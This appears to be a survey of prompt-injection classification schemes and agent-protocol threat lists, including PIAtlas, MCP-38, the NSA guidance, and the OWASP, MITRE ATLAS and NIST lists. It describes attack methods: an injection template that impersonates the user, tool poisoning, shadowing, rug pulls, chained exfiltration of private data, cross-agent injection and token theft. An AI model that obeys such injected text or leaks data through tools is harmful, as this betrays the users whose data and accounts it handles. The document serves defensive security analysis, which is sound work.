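| A role given to the model | Scenario framing | A role claimed by a human writer | Social engineering |
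| A fictional world | Scenario framing | A stated real-world purpose | Social engineering |
| A false claim about the model's own mode or environment | Scenario framing | A false claim about the outside world | Social engineering |
| A faked record of what the assistant said | Structural spoofing | An order about what it must say next | Output coercion |
| An argument against refusing | Social engineering | A ban on refusing | Output coercion |
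| A request to translate the instruction | Instruction manipulation | An instruction written in another language | Obfuscation |
| A label marking the instruction as important | Instruction manipulation | A real-world deadline | Social engineering |

The classification of hidden text depends on what the model receives. If a web page hides a sentence from human visitors but the model receives it as ordinary text, the hiding is part of the delivery. If the attacker writes the sentence in invisible characters and the model receives those characters, the hiding is obfuscation.

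People can apply these rules fairly consistently, at least when choosing classes. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attacks, and Damianakis labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. The two chose exactly the same set of classes for 87.3% of those 300, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. They never swapped authority in prose with authority in formatting, though that looks like the hardest boundary to draw. However, Damianakis was the only human annotator and is one of the taxonomy's authors, so nobody yet knows how well an outsider would apply the written rules.

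### One template, step by step

AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests prompt injection against agents, includes a widely used injection template. It is a short message inside a markup tag whose name presents the contents as information for the model. The writer poses as the user, addresses the model by name, calls the message important, asks the model to do one thing before the original task, and signs off with the user's name. Each test inserts its own request at a placeholder.

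1. *Obfuscation.* The message is in ordinary English with nothing to decode, so this class does not apply.
2. *Structural spoofing.* The tag presents the message as a notice to the model. This counts even though the tag doesn't name the system as its source, so the class applies.
3. *Output coercion.* Nothing in the template restricts the form of the reply, so the class does not apply.
4. *Scenario framing.* Addressing the model by name gives it no new identity or setting. This class does not apply either.
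5. *Social engineering.* The writer claims in prose to be the person who set the task. PIAtlas calls this technique an authority claim and the sub-technique requester impersonation.
6. *Instruction manipulation.* The request appears as an extra step attached to the user's task, which is the technique of task embedding.

The template therefore belongs to three classes. The paper is less consistent about which techniques the template uses. One of its tables also counts the word that marks the message as important, a separate technique of instruction manipulation, but the paper's card for AgentDojo leaves it out.

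### What the classes leave out

Damianakis and Psounis deliberately keep the six steps independent of an attack's goal, its delivery, and the search method, including whether a person or a program wrote the message. They define delivery broadly, to include which tool result carries the message, whether placement is direct or indirect, the channel, the medium, how text appears on a page, and the spreading of an attack over several turns. They label each turn of a multi-turn attack separately. If an image contains a readable instruction, they classify the words and treat the image as delivery. The scheme does not cover images altered to influence a model without containing a readable instruction.

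Because PIAtlas classifies injected text by how it is built, most attacks on agent protocols get no class of their own. When an attacker poisons an MCP tool description, PIAtlas classifies the injected text but not its delivery through the description. The same goes for instructions stored in an agent's memory or passed on by another agent. A rug pull is entirely outside the scheme because it depends on when the tool changes. Damianakis and Psounis say the ingenuity in many disclosed incidents was in the delivery, so a team that tested all six classes through a single channel could still miss the most important attack.

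Attacks that contain no request, such as the fake weather forecast from the previous section, are also hard to classify under this scheme. The nearest fit is probably PIAtlas's entry for false premises, under social engineering. But the tests compare a text with the bare command behind it, which a forecast doesn't have.

### Adding and merging classes

Damianakis and Psounis set out in advance what would make them change the list. A new class must meet four conditions:

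- it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers;
- it can't become a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism;
- it recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents;
- a distinct kind of defence targets it.

Two classes can be merged if models turn out to process the two parts of the text in a single decision, or if all the techniques of one class fit into the other without changing how they work.

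Every candidate for a new class has so far been rejected. Gradual escalation over a conversation counts as commitment, a social engineering technique, spread over several turns. Long runs of invented exchanges and forged reasoning count as fabricated dialogue. Strings found by an optimiser are classified by their surface form, since optimisation is a search method.

### The case for six

Damianakis and Psounis call the choice of six parts a heuristic approximation and give three reasons for it. First, the known attacks seem to change either one of the six parts or something deliberately left out of the classification. Second, each part can change while the other five stay the same, which they demonstrate by writing one request in six ways. Third, six is a practical level of detail, because finer divisions describe how a part changes and coarser ones merge choices that attackers make separately.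 They accept that other numbers are possible. For example, they say that merging social engineering with scenario framing "would still make sense", though it would lose the distinction between a reason and a situation.

The first reason is that they found no need for a seventh class among 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because they assigned nearly half of those categories to other axes. A category that fits none of the six classes can often go under delivery or search method instead, so the classes fit well partly because of how their boundaries were drawn. The second reason shows that a writer can vary the six parts independently, but not that a model responds to them through six separate decisions, which the merging rule depends on.

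Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They put one fixed request into 212 templates with different formatting, separators and stated sources, and placed each in a web page that an agent had to summarise. Some templates said in a plain sentence that the text came from the user, and others imitated chat headers. Templates that named the user as the source were 24% of the total but made up the entire top 5% when ranked by how strongly the model represented the request as user text. They had trained the classifier only on genuine role markers, so a claim in prose was shifting the same internal feature as a real marker.

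PIAtlas puts those two kinds of template in different classes, prose under social engineering and imitation headers under structural spoofing. It also splits imitations of a role's style, classing forged reasoning in the assistant's voice as structural spoofing and an unlabelled message in the user's voice as social engineering. Ye and colleagues, however, explain both by the same confusion about roles. This is quite good evidence against the current boundary between the classes, but it doesn't justify merging them, because it has no bearing on flattery, deadlines or moral argument. Moving claims about who is speaking into structural spoofing would fit the measurements better, but the published criteria only cover merging whole classes. The measurements also come from four models of moderate size, and a shared feature might still affect more than one later decision.

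Obfuscation is an odd member of the list for other reasons. It is the only class that can share a span with another, and annotators have to undo it before they can apply the other tests. It acts mainly on whatever inspects the text. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, a newsletter post about a scheme for security testers, separates techniques that manipulate the model from evasions that get text past filters. Under that division, obfuscation would be a second label attached to any of the other five classes. But some obfuscated attacks also work on a model with no filter in front of it, when safety training has covered only the plain wording, so treating obfuscation as its own class, as Damianakis and Psounis do, is also defensible.

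Non-semantic sequences fit the class badly under either arrangement. They are strings with no readable meaning, usually found by an optimiser, that make a model more likely to comply. PIAtlas lists them under obfuscation, whose mechanism is how legible the text is to inspection, but its own entry says they act on the model's processing "rather than on inspection". If such a string raises compliance while the source, reason, situation and the rest stay the same, it is the nearest thing in the catalogue to a seventh mechanism. It might still fail the last of the four conditions for a new class, because perplexity filters are already among the defences against obfuscation.

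That condition assumes that different mechanisms call for different defences, which nobody has tested across the six classes. Damianakis and Psounis leave class-by-class tests of defences to future work. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that training models to follow a ranking of instructions also improved their resistance to types of injection absent from the training, although PIAtlas assigns that defence to instruction manipulation alone. The survey also describes conflicting results on jailbreaks, which are a different attack. One group found internal directions that transfer between jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues found varied and often non-linear features behind successful ones. The conflict suggests that researchers can't yet tell how many mechanisms there are by examining a model's internals.

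Damianakis and Psounis also looked for their categories in the attack texts. They used an encoder to turn 4,663 templates into vectors, instructing it to represent rhetorical strategy and not topic, and then grouped the vectors without using the labels. The groups agreed with the labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by their source benchmark scored 0.40. Templates from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same group, even when they used identical techniques, so each benchmark's wording still strongly affected the grouping. The labels were combinations of classes and techniques, and the result would be much the same if the top level had five classes or seven.

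Two kinds of experimental result could show that six is the wrong number of classes. The first is a recurring change to the injected text that raises compliance when the request and delivery are held constant and all six parts stay at their defaults. The second is a comparison across many models in which two classes activate the same internal features and the same defences stop both.

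## Threat lists drawn from agent protocols

Researchers find some threats by reading a protocol's specification and asking, wherever one component trusts another, what an adversary could control there. Examples include a tool that changes after approval and a stolen access token. PIAtlas has no category for either, because neither depends on how an attacker words an instruction. The method can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, but it also tends to produce entries that would apply to any networked software, and researchers disagree about how much of what it finds is new.

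### From a specification to 38 threats

Shen and colleagues built MCP-38, published in March 2026, in four phases. They first divided MCP into four surfaces: the user's approvals, the client, the messages between client and server, and the server with its tools. For each, they asked what an adversary could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust", and how that would affect the model's decisions or the system's integrity. One answer for the server surface was the text of a tool's description.

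They then compared each candidate threat with existing lists, mainly two from OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, and ATT&CK, the MITRE Corporation's catalogue of attackers' methods. They also used earlier academic lists of MCP attacks. A candidate got a new number only if the existing entries missed it or described it too broadly. They merged candidates that had the same cause and attack surface, and separated those that needed different remedies.

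In the third phase, a candidate stayed on the list only if there was evidence that someone had carried out the attack, in a laboratory or in production. The evidence could be a CVE record, a security advisory, a published demonstration or a report from a public registry of MCP servers. Shen and colleagues don't report how many candidates they started with, so readers can't tell how strict this filter was.

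The standard of evidence for the entries appears to have been fairly loose. Four of them, including approval fatigue and tampering with messages in transit, cite only an OWASP list of risks, which is not a record of attacks. The summary table defines command injection as unchecked model output reaching a command line, and cites a CVE in a client package called mcp-remote as confirmation. In that flaw, the dangerous text came from a malicious server during login, not from a model. The entry on sandbox escape cites the same CVE, but the flaw let a server run commands on the user's machine and didn't show any sandbox failing.

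In the last phase they grouped the threats by the kind of remedy each one needs.

| Category | Entries | Underlying weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | 6 | The model chooses tools by reading free text | Check and clean tool descriptions |
| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | 6 | The protocol does not separate retrieved data from commands | Isolate contexts in the host |
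| Identity, trust and supply chain | 12 | Servers need not prove who they are or that their content is unchanged | Signatures, authentication, secure coding |
| Access control and logic drift | 8 | Agents plan over many steps without fixed limits | Enforce policies while the agent runs |
| Data exfiltration and resource abuse | 6 | Agents combine data from several tools, often unseen by network monitoring | Monitor data flows, set quotas |

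This grouping helps a team divide the work, but Shen and colleagues don't apply it consistently. Their text puts ordinary web vulnerabilities in the third category, but their table puts them in the second. Command injection is also in the second category, whose remedy is to isolate contexts, but isolation wouldn't fix a server that passes unchecked text to a command line.

*MCP-DPT* (2026) sorts MCP threats by where a defence must act rather than by the kind of defence. For poisoned descriptions, for example, MCP-38 recommends a single remedy, cleaning the text, but says both public registries and host applications should apply it. A team that knows the remedy but not where it should be applied may assume that someone else has applied it.

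Shen and colleagues also compared five security products with their list of 38 threats. They write that the products together cover at most 18, but their table lists only 10 distinct threats as covered. None of the products covered indirect prompt injection through data.

### Attacks that mislead the model

Tool poisoning is possible because a tool's documentation is also input to the model, and the person approving the tool may never see all of it. Besides the description, the server supplies a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts and can also contain instructions. MCP-38 lists this separately as full schema poisoning, citing researchers at the security company CyberArk who got a model to follow text in a field they had added.

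Shadowing is possible because the model reads the descriptions from every server together. For example, a weather tool's description might affect who is copied on the user's emails. The weather tool never has to run, and the call looks normal in the email tool's logs. The term "shadowing" is used loosely, even within MCP-38. Its summary table defines cross-server shadowing as a conflict between tool names, but the full entry describes the attack above.

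Chaining can work even when every tool is legitimate. Suppose a user has good reasons to allow one tool that reads private files and another that posts to a public page. An injected instruction can lead the agent to pass the first tool's output to the second. Each call is within the agent's permissions, so checking calls one at a time doesn't reveal the attack. The GitHub MCP case followed this pattern. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, which it calls cross-primitive escalation, in which read-only access to data triggers an action that changes something.

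A host can stop chaining only if it knows what each tool can do and tracks what the agent has already read. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) discussed several open proposals for labelling tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out. A host could use these labels to notice when one session had all three capabilities.

### Attacks that may or may not need a misled model

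Tool squatting can exploit identical or similar tool names. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, recommends that names be unique within a server but allows them to repeat across servers, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search". If the names are identical, the host's code may decide which tool runs, and a bad rule can pick the wrong one without the model being fooled. If the names are only similar, the attacker has to mislead either the model or the person installing the server. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name, but warns that the server's own name may not be unique either.

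Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) turned the problem of names into a falsifiable claim in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They connected several servers at once and measured how often a tool from the wrong server ran under different rules for resolving names. Few entries in protocol threat lists come with such a test.

In a rug pull, a server changes a tool between its approval and its use. MCP does not tie an approval to a fixed version of a tool, so the server can change the description, or keep the description and change the code behind it. A new description still has to mislead the model, but new code works without doing so because the agent calls the tool as before and the tool does something else.

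The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration that combined a rug pull with shadowing. A malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new text led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted server. The NSA adds that an approved server can often gain new capabilities without further approval from the user.

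Attackers can also steal access tokens with or without misleading a model. An access token is a string that gives permission to use a service, and MCP relies on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Attackers can take a token from a log, intercept it on the network, or get an agent to read it from a settings file and send it out. A defence against injection would prevent only the last of these.

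### Ordinary software and network faults

In a confused-deputy attack, a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The email assistant from the first section is a confused deputy, but the version in most MCP threat lists involves no model. It affects proxy servers, which connect many clients to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has agreed to give the proxy access, the service stores that consent. If an attacker's client then requests access through the same proxy, the service may recognise the identity and skip the consent screen.

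Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that must all hold for this attack to work. The main fix is for the proxy to ask the user to approve each client separately.

Replay means capturing a valid message or token and sending it again. In a related fault, token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it. The specification forbids this, but its rules on token lifetime were weaker. In May 2026 the NSA complained that the core specification did not require tokens to expire or be replaced.

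MCP-38 groups session hijacking with replay. The July 2026 revision of MCP abolished sessions, but a similar attack is still possible. A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. If the server doesn't check who is sending the handle, anyone who guesses or steals it can reach another user's data. The official security page now warns of this "state handle hijacking", which servers can prevent by verifying the caller on every request.

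That page lists only attacks that exploit ordinary software or network faults and leaves out tool poisoning, probably because it is meant to accompany the rules on authorisation. A developer who took it for a complete list would miss all the attacks that work by misleading a model.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) has a similar emphasis. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. One of its six classes of vulnerability is prompt injection, and the other five are conventional, such as missing authentication and error messages that reveal too much. One of the five is answering requests before the opening handshake has finished, but the July revision removed the handshake, so this class became obsolete for new deployments within two months of the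 draft's publication.

### What the specification requires on trust

MCP follows the usual convention for internet standards, in which MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD a recommendation. This affects how to read a threat list. A server that ignores a MUST has a bug, while one that ignores a SHOULD may still comply with the protocol. If the specification does not mention a threat, the gap is in the protocol's design.

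*AgentRFC* (2026) sorts its findings on this basis. It classes prompt sanitising as mandatory in MCP, and token expiry, user consent and logging as only recommended. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It checks formal models of five protocols and, where possible, replays the failures on real software. Syed's draft assumes that MCP has no binding security requirements, but *AgentRFC* identifies some.

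The July 2026 rule about trusting tools applies only to annotations, which clients MUST treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are an optional field for hints about behaviour, such as whether a tool only reads data. The description is a separate field, and the page on tools has no equivalent rule for it. The general principles in the previous revision, from Model Context Protocol (2025), were broader and covered "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", but distrusting them was a recommendation to implementers rather than a requirement. The July page doesn't define a trusted server, so each host has to decide which servers to trust.

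A host can also disregard untrusted annotations much more easily than untrusted descriptions. If an unknown server labels its tool as read-only, the host can ignore the label and ask the user to confirm each call. The host can't ignore the tool's description, because the model needs it to identify the tool's purpose. It can clean the text or refuse the tool; otherwise, the model receives whatever the server wrote.

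Most of the other mandatory rules on the page apply to servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit how often tools run and sanitise outputs. These rules protect users from careless servers, but a malicious server can break them. The client can help protect against a malicious server by confirming sensitive operations, showing the user what data is about to be sent, and checking results before the model reads them. These checks are only recommended (SHOULD), as is having a person who can refuse a tool call.

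The rules on changing tools have the same weakness. A server's list of tools may change over time, but not as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. Replacing a description after its second use, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, seems to break that rule. The server should also announce changes to subscribed clients, but an attacker has no reason to do so. The page does not require the client to ask for approval again when a description changes.

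### Discovery, registration and delegation

Agents that talk to one another have further points of trust. Ferrag and colleagues map 14 attacks against MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). Seven apply to all four protocols: prompt injection, supply-chain or metadata poisoning, token theft and replay, message interception, message replay, denial of service and insecure configuration. Apart from prompt injection and some metadata poisoning, these attacks would apply to almost any networked service. The other seven depend more on what each protocol does.

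| Attack | Protocols | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent discovery spoofing | A2A, ANP | Forges the answer to a search for agents |
| Rogue agent registration | A2A, ANP | Registers a malicious or look-alike agent |
| Peer discovery poisoning | ANP | Gets malicious agents onto a list of peers |
| Cross-agent prompt injection | A2A, ANP | Plants instructions that one agent passes to another |
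| Capability escalation | ANP, ACP | Gains rights that nobody granted |
| Credential theft by proxy abuse | MCP, ANP, ACP | Gets a proxy to make calls with its own higher rights |
| Schema poisoning | ACP | Corrupts the schema that validates messages |

The first three attacks exploit how agents find each other. A2A agents rely on Agent Cards when they delegate, so a forged card can divert both the task and its data. In rogue registration, the card may be genuine, but the agent behind it is malicious. ANP agents search for available peers and then read their descriptions, so an attacker who corrupts the list of peers controls which ones they consider.

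Ferrag and colleagues propose signed discovery responses against spoofing, and approved lists and stricter admission rules against rogue agents. The two attacks need different defences because a signature proves who published a card but can't prove that the card is truthful. ANP's built-in identity system lets an agent prove that it controls an identity without relying on a central authority, but it has the same limit because a malicious agent can also have a valid identity.

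Delegation lets an injection spread because one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and the second agent may have no record of what the first one read. A2A's "user" label doesn't show whether text came from a web page two steps earlier. Ferrag and colleagues also describe agents that keep delegating subtasks to one another until they run out of resources.

An attack can also cross from one protocol to another, which Syed calls protocol pivoting. An injected instruction reaches an agent that uses MCP, the agent delegates work over A2A, and the receiving agent inherits the trust placed in the first. Defenders who study each protocol separately could miss the connection. Syed does not measure such attacks and leaves them for further analysis.

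A protocol missing from a row of the matrix may still be vulnerable to that attack. Ferrag and colleagues give an impact and a mitigation for each attack, but no evidence for the individual pairings of attack and protocol. For instance, they do not list capability escalation under MCP, but *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) describes it in an early version of MCP. Servers in that version declared their own capabilities without verification, and could later use capabilities they had never declared.

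Anbiaee and colleagues compare MCP, A2A and ANP with Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats through shared documents. They rate twelve risks by likelihood and impact at three stages: when someone sets up a component, while it runs, and when it changes. Rug pulls fit naturally in the third stage, whereas a list sorted by component has no natural place for them. The ratings are qualitative judgements, and the paper describes its catalogue as a set of "threat hypotheses". *A2ABreak* (2026), which analyses the A2A specification itself, objects that this comparison rests on a literature review. The objection holds for the list of threats, which Anbiaee and colleagues took from published reports, but not for their experiment on tool names.

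### Harm without an attacker

Gaire and colleagues distinguish adversarial threats from safety hazards, which need no adversary, and set the two side by side.

| What suffers | Adversarial threat | Safety hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Someone tampers with a tool or its data | The model misunderstands a tool and calls it wrongly |
| Confidentiality | A malicious server steals data | An over-broad tool exposes private data by accident |
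| Availability | Someone floods a server with requests | An agent repeats calls in a runaway loop |

They argue that the two columns are hard to separate in MCP. An attacker's document may lead a model to act as though it had permission to delete a database. Conversely, a model may invent a value for a tool's argument and send private data to a public log, causing an unintended security breach.

Distinguishing attacks from accidents is still useful for choosing defences. Narrower permissions limit the damage from both, whereas signing a tool's description helps only against someone who alters it. MCP-38 includes both without marking which is which. Several of its entries, such as excessive permissions and leaks caused by combining harmless pieces of data, can do harm with no attacker present.

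### New attacks or known faults

Shen and colleagues call the manipulation of agents through text a "structurally new attack class" with no direct equivalent in classical software security. Shadowing is probably the best support for this claim. In conventional software, the documentation of one package can't change what another package does, but in MCP it can. They also point out that ATT&CK could classify tool poisoning only as a supply-chain compromise, which leaves out how the attack works.

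However, the underlying fault is that instructions are mixed with data, a problem programmers already knew from SQL injection. Much of the rest has precedents too. Gaire and colleagues compare MCP servers with browser extensions and with the package registries npm and PyPI. These began as open systems, suffered from malicious packages, and then adopted signing, publisher checks and reputation systems. The NSA's guidance supports both views. It describes dynamic tool use and implicit trust between agents as novel risks, but treats a serious flaw in an MCP testing tool as the return of a well-known weakness.

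The contents of MCP-38 mostly support the second view. Roughly a dozen of its 38 threats always depend on a misled model, and several more, such as token theft, sometimes do. The remaining half or so would exist even if a conventional program made the calls. One of the references is a 2007 CVE about the handling of input and output streams, published 17 years before MCP appeared. Shen and colleagues say three threats, including rug pulls, have no OWASP equivalent, but their comparison table places all three under OWASP categories. They may mean that those categories are too broad to be useful, which is a weaker claim.

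A more practical test of novelty is whether established fixes work, and the July 2026 revision provides some evidence. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now check a login response against the issuer they expected, if the response names one, and must not reuse credentials with a different issuer. The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, one of the four conditions for the confused-deputy attack, but keeps it available for older systems. These are standard web security measures, and they directly address the ordinary faults.

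The same list of changes does not address whether to trust a tool's description. One change even loosens the schema rules, making it harder to apply the strict list of permitted fields that Shen and colleagues recommend against schema poisoning. So the claim of novelty holds only for a fairly small group of attacks, which are forms of indirect prompt injection that arrive by a new route. Older fixes only partly help with these, since a signature can show that a description has changed since the user approved it, but not that the approved version was harmless.

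## Lists kept by standards bodies and security organisations

A new version of a protocol can make a published threat list partly obsolete within months. Some organisations therefore revise their lists as systems and attacks change. OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks, one for LLM applications and one for agents. MITRE keeps ATLAS, a matrix of attackers' methods against AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a report that defines attacks on machine learning. All three organisations rely heavily on expert judgement.

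A ranked list helps a team with limited time decide which risks to deal with first. Testers can use a matrix of adversary behaviour to plan an exercise, and analysts can use it to retrace an incident step by step. A terminology standard defines terms so that people writing rules, contracts and research papers can use them in the same way.

| Document | What it sorts by | How an entry gets in | Where prompt injection sits |
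|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (August 2026) | Priority of the risk | Practitioners vote, and incident records adjust the result | LLM01, the top entry |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) | What goes wrong in an agent | Experts propose and review | Mainly ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS (August 2026) | Attackers' aims and methods | Contributors submit techniques with evidence | Technique AML.T0051 |
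| NIST AI 100-2 (March 2025) | Attackers' objectives and capabilities | The report's authors decide | Separate direct and indirect attacks |

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains the list, says that hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The project's sponsors include F5 and WitnessAI, which sell security products, and the list's founder, Steve Wilson, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Such companies gain when customers worry about these risks, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how urgent the risks are, but not to doubt that they exist.

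Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs, another security vendor, that the project built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote determines three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because they did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgement.

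Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for agents, traced each risk through the three editions.

| Risk (2026 name) | Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Supply Chain | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 6 | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service |
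| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 9, as Overreliance |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 8 | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | None |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 | 8 | None |
| Improper Output Handling | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The prompt injection entry, LLM01, covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input may come from a user, a retrieved document, a tool, an image, an audio file or the agent's own memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that even a legitimate user's input can count. Damianakis and Psounis found that the entry also covers jailbreaks. LLM01 is therefore much broader than Willison's definition, which applies only when someone has joined untrusted text to trusted instructions.

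The project added no new categories in 2026. It classified instructions hidden in images and audio under LLM01, and attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour under Data and Model Poisoning. According to Respan, the project's leaders thought that narrow new categories would fragment the list without improving it.

### What a rank can show

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident count alone. The project's leaders call this a "defense effect". They argue that teams work so hard to stop injection that few clean examples reach public databases, so the count understates the risk.

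They may be right, but the same data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare. The explanation also seems at odds with Wilson's own view that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security, called injection an unsolved problem of architecture. Both claims could be true if defences outside the model are stopping the damage, but the incident counts don't show whether they are.

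The choice of databases may also affect the ranking, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, and a vendor may not regard a successful injection as a flaw in its product. Incidents are also hard to sort. The hostile email from the first section could count as prompt injection (the cause), disclosure of sensitive information (the result) or excessive agency (the condition that made it possible). Excessive agency means that an agent has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. Ranking these entries against one another compares different kinds of things, and if a classifier had to choose one label for the email, its choice would affect the ranking.

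Misinformation, by contrast, did poorly in the vote but ranked among the leading risks by incidents, and it finished seventh. The project's leaders take this as a warning that teams underestimate the risk of wrong answers now that agents act on them. Part of the gap could come from the database of AI harms, which would naturally contain many wrong answers. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incidents measure what has caused harm. The incident data are more limited than this suggests, because a count of reported cases doesn't give the rate of attacks or the damage done by a typical one.

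A rank also hides the distance between entries. Suppose the project gave each risk a score $v$ from the vote and $d$ from the incidents, both on the same scale, and ranked the risks by $0.75v + 0.25d$. Prompt injection ($P$) then finishes ahead of sensitive information disclosure ($S$) only if

$$v_P - v_S > \frac{d_S - d_P}{3}.$$

To rank first, prompt injection must lead the second-ranked risk in the vote by more than a third of the amount it trails by in the incident record. The ranking would be the same whether prompt injection cleared that threshold easily or only just, and whether the second-ranked risk was nearly as serious or only half as serious.

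Improper Output Handling, which concerns applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the list, notes that the entry's scope grew in the same edition. The entry fell because other risks rose past it, so its lower rank is not a reason to relax checks on output.

The rise of Excessive Agency has better support, from both the vote and the incidents. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the implied remedy of restricting agents. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restrictions could make it less secure. His objection doesn't contradict the evidence that much of the damage involves agents with broad permissions.

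### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), OWASP released its list for agents in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 security researchers and other contributors. Respan still treated it as current in September 2026. OWASP's LLM list covers models that are one component of an application, while its agentic list covers models that act, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. Many systems fit both descriptions, so OWASP advises teams to read the two lists together.

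| Entry | Name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the agent's identity or permissions |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent depends on an unsafe outside component |
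| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a command that lets an attacker take over a system |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted data distorts the agent's later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge or intercept messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through a network of agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust a persuasive agent and take unsafe actions |
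| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised agent departs from its intended role |

No entry is called "prompt injection". ASI01 is the closest, but an injected instruction can also poison an agent's memory, trigger a harmful command or travel in a message to another agent. The hostile email involves at least the first three entries, because it changes the assistant's goal, misuses its email tool and relies on the owner's permissions. As Auth0 summarises it, ASI08 can occur through a single fault, without an attacker.

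TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list as based on real incidents rather than theory. In its announcement, the project mainly credits expert input and review, and the large incident count came eight months later, for the other list. Several entries in the agent list clearly match real attacks, but no comparable data supports their order.

The list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which the security vendor Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, an email assistant that only needs to summarise messages would not be able to send them.

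### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE developed ATLAS from a matrix of attacks on machine learning that it created in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The columns of ATLAS are tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as gaining a foothold or stealing data. Each column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which have narrower sub-techniques. Case studies describe incidents as sequences of techniques.

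Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051. According to the text reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection*, attackers use it to get into a system, bypass its defences or issue privileged commands. What the attacker does next is a separate technique. In the email example, it is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in which the agent sends data out through a tool that can write or transmit. A matrix can record both steps, so nobody has to classify the attack as either an injection or a leak. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, helped MITRE add the exfiltration technique and other agent techniques.

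The three sub-techniques of AML.T0051 overlap. Direct and indirect injection differ in where the text comes from, while MITRE D3FEND's *Triggered* defines the third, triggered injection, as one set off by a user's action or some event. A hostile email that sits in a mailbox until its owner asks for a summary seems to be both indirect and triggered, so two analysts could follow the definitions and still code the same incident differently.

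Outside contributors propose many of the changes to MITRE ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, for their work on one phase of its development. That phase produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also introduced a public submission process and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

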